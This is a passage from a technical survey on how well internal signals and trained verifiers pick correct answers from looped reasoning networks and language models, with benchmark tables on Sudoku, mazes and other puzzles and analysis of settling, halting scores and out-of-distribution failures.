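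They then trained a classifier, a two-layer Transformer, that uses the whole path. For each loop, the states are averaged over all tokens in the answer, and the classifier uses the sequence of 32 averages to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They usually trained it on five runs per problem, each labelled right or wrong.

The method uses this probability as the score r:

1. Run the model 20 times from different random states, and score each run.
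2. Pick one of the 20 at random.
3. Accept it with probability exp((r − r_max) / β), where r_max is the highest score among the 20. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

With β = 0.1, the method has a 37% chance of accepting a run that scores 0.1 below the best, and a less than 1% chance of accepting one that scores 0.5 below. As before, accepted runs have probability proportional to exp(r/β). As β approaches zero, the method returns the highest-scoring run. Du and colleagues keep β above zero because the classifier makes mistakes, and always taking the top score would favour runs that it overrates.

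| Task | Classifier AUROC | One run | Majority vote | Vote weighted by classifier | Latent Thinking Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.884 | 32.6% | 33.3% | 37.5% | 38.5% |
| GSM-Symbolic (variants of GSM8K) | – | 26.5% | 26.9% | 30.1% | 30.5% |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 0.987 | 51.7% | 51.1% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.671 | 50.0% | 50.4% | 50.9% | 51.7% |
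| MBPP (short programs) | 0.807 | 27.8% | 28.8% | 29.5% | 29.9% |

The gains are modest, but on SVAMP the classifier came close to the maximum possible accuracy. Of the 1,000 test problems, 454 had no correct answer among the sampled runs and 486 had only correct answers. Selection could affect only the other 60, so the maximum was 54.6%. In that experiment the method reached 53.9%, which means it chose correctly on roughly 53 of the 60.

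With 16 loops instead of 32, the number of SVAMP problems with both right and wrong answers rose to 136, and the method reached 56.0%. On GSM8K it reached 43.4%, compared with 37.8% at 32 loops in the same experiment, although single runs were about equally accurate at both depths. Du and colleagues attribute the lost variety at 32 loops to overthinking. It also fits the tendency of Huginn's runs to behave alike from any starting point, which makes choosing among them less useful even with a good score.

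Du and colleagues also prove that if every score is within ε of the truth (1 for a correct run, 0 for a wrong one), accuracy is within √(4ε/β) of what a perfect score would give. With β = 0.1, guaranteeing a gap of at most ten percentage points requires ε to be at most 0.00025. They cite the classifier's high AUROC as a sign that ε is small, but AUROC measures only whether correct runs rank above wrong ones. The measured results are therefore much better evidence than the bound.

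The classifier transfers to some extent. When trained on CommonsenseQA, it still improved accuracy on the mathematics tasks, which suggests that different subjects share some signs of a failing run.

None of this tests preferences, because the labels came from answer keys and, for programs, from test cases. Of the five tasks, CommonsenseQA is the closest to having no rule for correctness, and there the classifier was weakest and the gain was only 1.7 points. Du and colleagues note that their score covers correctness but not qualities such as helpfulness or safety, and they suggest preference training as future work.

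### A trained verifier for written reasoning

Loops also occur outside the latent state. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) studies systems in which one language model writes a solution and a second either accepts it or rejects it with comments, after which the first revises. The loop ends when the second model accepts, so an accepted wrong solution is the text equivalent of a wrong fixed point.

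Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B in both roles. Without further training, the verifier gave higher scores each round while accuracy stagnated, and it accepted flawed solutions. On difficult science questions, accuracy was 11.4% with this verifier and 11.5% with no verification.

Their remedy relies on mistakes being easier to find with a correct solution at hand. They show the verifier a reference solution, record how it responds to a flawed attempt, and train the same model to respond that way without the reference. A second reward favours correct verdicts. With this verifier, accuracy on the difficult science questions rose to 42.4%. On a harder set that the model had never solved in their trial runs, accuracy rose from 1.5% to 21.0%. In mathematics, at an equal acceptance rate, the trained verifier's acceptances were right three to five times as often.

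This is good evidence that a model's approval of its own work can be nearly worthless before training and useful afterwards. But the training depended on reference solutions, and Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether the method extends to open-ended reasoning.

### When judges share an error

Approval is close to being the standard itself for some questions, such as which of two poems a reader enjoys more. When the question is something like which of two summaries is better, approval is only a proxy, because judges who don't check the source may prefer a well-written but inaccurate summary to an accurate one.

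Suppose that only 30% of judges prefer the correct answer to a particular wrong one. The fitted score then puts the correct answer ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, below the wrong one. More comparisons would only make the estimate of this gap more precise. If half of the starts led to each answer before training, then according to the formula above with β = 0.5, training would reduce the correct answer's share to about 16%. Further training could remove the correct answer's basin, and runs from different starts would then converge on the wrong answer.

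A score can also fail on answers unlike any that judges compared. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) advises against direct preference optimization when the stored comparisons cover the possible answers poorly. This method trains a model on those comparisons without fitting a separate score. *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* calls the method robust to answers that differ from those compared, but the first paper supports its warning with a worked example. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) adds that noisy preferences can pull a model far from its starting point and then keep pushing it in a biased direction. Changing the number of loops in a looped model could be enough to produce unfamiliar answers.

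Defenders of preference signals can reply that even an inaccurate score is useful if it ranks a correct candidate above the wrong ones somewhat more often than chance. A majority of many independent judges is then far more reliable than any one of them, by the voting arithmetic given earlier. The judge can also be weaker than the model it judges. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiments, a trained verifier with 1.7 billion parameters helped the 8-billion-parameter model about as much as that model's own untrained verification did (21.7% and 20.6% on hard mathematics). A trained verifier with 4 billion parameters reached 26.4%, close to the 27.4% of a full-size one.

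As with votes among runs, this reply works for random mistakes but not for shared ones. It depends on whether judges still do better than chance on the particular wrong answers that a network settles on. Testing this requires a sample of questions that someone has checked more carefully than the judges did, for instance by reading the source behind each summary.

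## How much accuracy is lost when the verifier is removed

Ren and Liu argue that a recursive reasoner settles on whichever fixed point it reaches first. Huang and colleagues reply that, with the right training, settling is evidence that the answer is correct. Sghaier and colleagues rely on the halting score instead, although it was a poor guide for choosing among candidate mazes. None of them has shown that a signal learned on one kind of problem works on another. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of puzzles, so it helps to compare the methods on the same puzzles, with and without a verifier.

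Shi and colleagues did this for six puzzles, using three trained copies of each network per puzzle. They marked an answer correct if it obeyed the original rules, so any shortest path through a maze counted. Without a verifier, TRM and Probabilistic TRM choose an answer by halting score, GRAM by process reward, and Equilibrium Reasoners by smallest residual.

Each cell gives accuracy in percent with a verifier, then without one. An ordinary TRM run produces only one answer, so it has a single figure.

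| Method | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | Light Up | Nurikabe | Tapa | Heyawake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM, ordinary run | 86.0 | 91.6 | 99.7 | 83.8 | 72.8 | 86.4 |
| TRM, 6,400 updates | 98.2 → 98.1 | 91.6 → 85.1 | 100 → 99.7 | 84.9 → 80.9 | 75.4 → 67.7 | 87.8 → 84.3 |
| Probabilistic TRM | 98.3 → 98.3 | 92.4 → 91.8 | 100 → 100 | 86.1 → 84.9 | 76.4 → 74.9 | 88.7 → 88.7 |
| GRAM | 97.5 → 97.2 | 90.8 → 84.7 | 99.7 → 99.1 | 91.9 → 86.1 | 52.3 → 43.1 | 97.1 → 93.6 |
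| Equilibrium Reasoners | 98.8 → 98.8 | 95.0 → 87.4 | 91.4 → 80.2 | 77.1 → 57.7 | 26.7 → 17.4 | 31.6 → 18.8 |
| Attractor Models | 94.8 → 94.8 | 80.7 → 53.6 | 100 → 100 | 89.0 → 87.6 | 82.2 → 78.1 | 94.2 → 92.2 |
| Input-Conditioned Search | 99.9 → 99.7 | 100 → 99.1 | 100 → 100 | 95.9 → 88.4 | 95.9 → 86.7 | 99.1 → 94.5 |

On Sudoku-Extreme, no method in the table loses more than 0.3 percentage points. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of network, which solves Sudokus by gradually lowering an internal score. When the network solved several views of each puzzle, using this score to choose among the answers was within 0.2 points of choosing with the answer key. Most work on recursive reasoners uses Sudoku, which may be why their internal signals are thought to be more reliable than results on the other puzzles justify.

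The largest loss is on Maze-Hard, where the accuracy of Attractor Models drops by 27.1 points. The models found a valid shortest path in 80.7% of the mazes but returned a different answer in a third of those.

Equilibrium Reasoners are the best test of whether settling stays informative on other puzzles, because Shi and colleagues retrained them for each one. When at least one run has the right answer, choosing the run with the smallest residual almost always finds it on Sudoku, but misses it on a quarter of Nurikabe puzzles and about 40% of Heyawake puzzles. These networks solved few Tapa or Heyawake puzzles even with a verifier, so poor training could explain both the low solve rates and the selection errors on those puzzles. Poor training explains the Light Up results less well, because the networks found a correct answer to 91.4% of those puzzles, yet choosing by residual still lowered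 accuracy by 11 points. Training that makes settling reliable on Sudoku evidently doesn't do so for every puzzle.

Probabilistic TRM loses at most 1.5 points without a verifier, but this is weaker evidence for the halting score than it seems, because a method that rarely finds new correct answers has few to lose. Adding noise raised the share of mazes for which the model found a valid path only from 91.6% to 92.4%. In Sghaier and colleagues' own test, noise raised that share by about seven points, but choosing answers by the halting score lost most of the gain. It is unclear why noise helped so much less in the later comparison.

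Input-Conditioned Search has the highest accuracy both with and without a verifier, apart from ties on Light Up. Without the verifier, it loses 9.2 points on Tapa and 7.5 on Nurikabe, but only 0.9 on mazes. One likely reason for the small loss on mazes is that rotating or reflecting a maze often leads the model to a valid path. Shi and colleagues took 42 mazes on which TRM had settled on a wrong answer and ran it on the seven rotated and reflected versions of each. In 72.5% of these runs, TRM found a valid shortest path at some point. The equivalent figure for Sudoku puzzles on which it had settled on a wrong answer was 35.4%.

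Without a verifier, the method solved 91.7% of 60 puzzles from the official selection of Pencil Puzzle Bench, while the best general-purpose language model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 78.3%. The language models had the rules in their prompts, so they could in principle check their own work. However, they had one attempt per puzzle, and the recursive reasoners had trained on each puzzle type.

### When more computation makes the answer worse

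The long TRM runs show most directly how much a verifier helps. Shi and colleagues ran TRM for 6,400 updates, about 400 times its usual limit, and returned the answer with the highest halting score in the run. Accuracy fell from 91.6% to 85.1% on Maze-Hard and by two to five points on Nurikabe, Tapa and Heyawake. It stayed the same on Light Up and rose only on Sudoku, from 86.0% to 98.1%.

With a verifier, the same long runs did at least as well as the ordinary ones on all six puzzles. On mazes they did no better, so the extra updates produced essentially no new solutions, only more wrong answers to be scored. In about 65 of every 1,000 mazes, the run contained a valid shortest path, but a wrong answer scored higher.

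Further updates rarely correct wrong maze answers. Shi and colleagues followed the answers that differed from the stored path after 16 updates, some of which were valid alternative paths. In their standard maze networks, at most 5.6% of these answers met the test for changing later, and the networks returned to at least 95% of them after a disturbance. Wrong Sudoku answers mostly kept changing, so a longer run might reach the solution.

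Other networks show a similar split between puzzles. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) gave their own network more steps at test time than it had in training. The extra steps helped most on Sudoku and an arithmetic task, and did little for mazes or ARC-AGI.

Stopping at the first answer with a halting score above zero avoids comparing thousands of candidates. On Sudoku, Shi and colleagues found that when computation was scarce, this rule did better than running to the end and taking the highest-scoring answer, because it left more updates for the unsolved puzzles. With a large budget, running to the end did better, because the network could replace an early mistake that had passed the threshold. A user without a verifier therefore needs solved examples of the same kind of puzzle to decide both how long to run the network and which answer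 to take.

### How far to trust the comparison

Some of the differences in the table amount to very few puzzles. The Tapa test set has only 65 puzzles, so each one accounts for about 1.5 percentage points. Without the verifier, Probabilistic TRM solves one fewer Tapa puzzle on average, and Input-Conditioned Search solves six fewer. The largest losses are much more reliable: Equilibrium Reasoners solves about 22 fewer of the 115 Nurikabe puzzles, and Attractor Models solves 271 fewer of the 1,000 mazes.

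Without a verifier, Input-Conditioned Search averaged 88.4% accuracy on Nurikabe across three trained copies, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Its 0.8-point lead over Attractor Models is therefore too small to show that it is more accurate.

The long TRM runs, Probabilistic TRM and GRAM use the same amount of search with and without a verifier, so their losses come from choosing the wrong candidate. But Input-Conditioned Search may try up to 96 altered puzzles with a verifier and only 24 without one, and its stopping rule also changes. Some of its 9.2-point loss on Tapa could therefore come from searching less. On Sudoku, Shi and colleagues also ran a test that limited both conditions to at most 16 altered puzzles. Accuracy was 99.63% with a verifier and 99.42% without. They report no such test for Tapa.

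Shi and colleagues are also comparing their own method with its rivals. They seem to have taken some care, since they found and corrected an error in the published code for Attractor Models that had made training fail. But they had more reason to tune their own search than anyone else's, and the gap between their result for Probabilistic TRM on mazes and the original result shows how much can depend on who runs a method. So the losses within each row are better evidence than the ranking of the rows.

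### What a settled answer is worth

The comparison requires every method to answer every puzzle. Many users could instead withhold an answer when the network has not settled, and they would want to know how often the remaining answers are right.

Suppose a network answers 86% of puzzles correctly, as TRM does on Sudoku-Extreme, and 99% of its correct runs settle. Out of 10,000 puzzles, it answers 8,600 correctly, 8,514 of them in runs that settle, and gets the other 1,400 wrong. If 6% of the wrong runs settle, they add 84 wrong answers, and 99% of settled answers are correct. If 90% of the wrong runs settle, they add 1,260 wrong answers, and only 87% of settled answers are correct. Settling is then almost no evidence that an answer is correct, since 86% of all answers are correct anyway.

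The 99%, 6% and 90% are made up, but trained networks come close to both cases. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) measured accuracy among settled answers only. They compared FPRM, the network described earlier that stops when its residual is small, with their own network, QRR. In QRR, each cell's part of the state can rotate without changing the decoded answer, and the test for settling ignores this rotation. The last column below follows from their other figures and each network's overall accuracy.

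| Network and task | Runs that settled | Settled answers that were correct | Wrong runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPRM, Sudoku-Extreme | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |
| QRR, Sudoku-Extreme | 98.0% | 99.9% | about 5% |
| FPRM, Maze-Unique | 96.4% | 98.2% | about 33% |
| QRR, Maze-Unique | 98.0% | 98.5% | about 49% |

Every FPRM run settles on Sudoku, so settling can't be used to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. QRR settles on nearly all of its correct answers and very few of its wrong ones, so seeing a run settle multiplies the odds that its answer is correct by about 20. The QRR result agrees with the perfect AUROC that Helbling and colleagues measured on the same benchmark for a network trained on its own mistakes.

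FPRM's result probably arises because the network takes smaller steps when its state keeps circling, so the change per step eventually falls below the threshold whether or not the answer is correct. Park and Rusch allowed up to 35,000 steps on Sudoku, and 5% of the runs needed more than about 3,800. A shorter limit would have stopped those runs before they settled, which might have excluded many of the wrong answers.

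The maze figures look good for both networks mostly because the networks solve nearly all of these mazes anyway. QRR gets 97.0% right overall and 98.5% when it settles. About half of its wrong runs settle, so settling only doubles the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy among settled answers can therefore be high even when settling is weak evidence of correctness, so it needs to be compared with accuracy over all answers.

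These rates varied widely with QRR's design. When Park and Rusch removed its momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, only 79.6% of Sudoku runs settled, but still only 0.1% of the settled answers were wrong. When they put FPRM's core into the version with momentum, every run settled and 23.0% of the answers were wrong. When all the cells had to share a single rotation, the network solved 91.3% of the puzzles but never passed the settling test.

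Park and Rusch set the settling threshold separately for each task and report the saved version of QRR that did best in evaluation, so QRR's 0.1% may be somewhat optimistic. But the difference between that and FPRM's 8.9% is too large for these choices to explain.

The solutions stored in the training data also affect how often wrong answers persist. Shi and colleagues retrained TRM on the same 1,000 mazes but replaced each stored path with another shortest path chosen at random. After retraining, more than half of the answers that differed from the stored paths later changed, compared with at most 5.6% before.

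However, the new labels also cut the share of mazes where the network found a valid shortest path to 53.1%. The network seems to have relied on the consistent convention behind the original paths. Training against the nearest of eight valid paths gave 64.2%, still far below the result with the original labels. Making wrong answers less stable gives extra computation more chance to help, but it is not enough to make a network more useful.

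### Puzzles unlike those in training

All of these rates come from test puzzles of the kind the network trained on. HRM's failures on nearly finished Sudokus showed that a network can fail on an easier puzzle if it is unfamiliar, and several experiments deliberately use problems that differ from the training puzzles.

Shakhvalieva and colleagues built an arithmetic task in which the network is given a row of digits and a final value and has to restore the missing operations. Given 3, 4, 5 and the value 17, for example, it should multiply the first two numbers and add the third. The training problems had values from 0 to 101. On new combinations of digits with values in that range, TRM got 98.8% right, but with values from 102 to 201 it got 36.2%. HRM's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 13.8%, and the team's own network fell from 96.3% to 71.2%.

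A network's accuracy on familiar values can be a poor guide to its accuracy on larger ones. Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained eight versions of their network, varying only how far the gradient passed back through the loop. The version that did best on familiar values scored 99.6% on them but only 17.9% on larger values. The version they adopted was about three percentage points less accurate on familiar values but four times as accurate on larger ones.

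They did not report whether the halting score or the residual gave any warning of these errors. But the Bayes calculation shows that a settled answer would be less likely to be correct even if right and wrong runs settled at the same rates as before. With 36.2% of answers correct and the same illustrative rates, a settled answer is right 90% of the time, down from 99%, when 6% of wrong runs settle. When 90% of wrong runs settle, it is right only 38% of the time. If harder problems also make wrong runs settle more often, both figures are too high.

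Some differences from the training data barely reduce accuracy. In the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells changes step by step under fixed rules, and the network must predict the grid after a given number of steps. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' network averaged 65.8% on tests that went beyond its training, including predictions up to ten steps further ahead, compared with 66.1% on familiar tests. Because other differences can have very different effects, there is reason to test the particular one a user expects.

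HRM and TRM cannot take a 16×16 Sudoku without further training, because they have no learned vectors for the extra symbols. Freinschlag and colleagues' network can, because it treats all symbols alike. They report that what it learned from 9×9 puzzles carries over to 4×4, 16×16 and 25×25 ones, but some of its completed grids may still be wrong. A rule checker would catch these errors at any size. Without one, the user receives a completed grid every time and can detect a wrong one only if some internal signal is low for it.

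Shi and colleagues removed clues from Sudokus until each had at least two valid solutions, then tested a TRM trained only on puzzles with one solution. It returned a valid grid for 99.25% of 3,072 such puzzles. This is higher than its accuracy on ordinary Sudoku-Extreme, presumably because more grids now count as correct. Multiple solutions did much more harm in training. A network trained on puzzles with missing clues, but with only one stored solution for each, scored 49.8% on the same test. Multiple solutions may therefore cause trouble on Maze-Hard mainly through the training labels, and a network trained on problems with unambiguous labels could still do well on ambiguous ones.

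When a puzzle has no solution, every answer is wrong, so the only good outcome is a warning. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) describes how to build unsolvable puzzles for testing language models. A program adds conflicting constraints to a puzzle or removes a connection that every route needs, and an exact solver then confirms that no solution exists. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable test of recursive reasoners.

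Shi and colleagues' experiment with false digits, described earlier, had a different purpose, but it shows that TRM can settle completely on a puzzle that has no solution. A Sudoku-Extreme puzzle has one solution, so adding a digit that contradicts it makes the puzzle unsolvable. When TRM continued from its solved state, the state was settled at the end in 99.1% of cases, and the answer was still the original solution, which contradicts the added digit. Because these runs started from a solved state, they do not show how often a fresh run would settle.

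The halting score may also become less reliable on such puzzles. In the tests limited to 16 altered Sudokus, removing the verifier lowered accuracy by 0.2 points when the network proposed the added digits. When Shi and colleagues chose the cells and digits at random, it lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, from 99.34% to 97.45%. Most random digits are wrong, so most of those altered puzzles had no solution. The search without a verifier also stopped sooner, after an average of 50 updates instead of 64, which suggests that it was accepting wrong answers with positive halting scores. The two searches differed slightly in other settings, so a direct test on unsolvable puzzles would be much better evidence.
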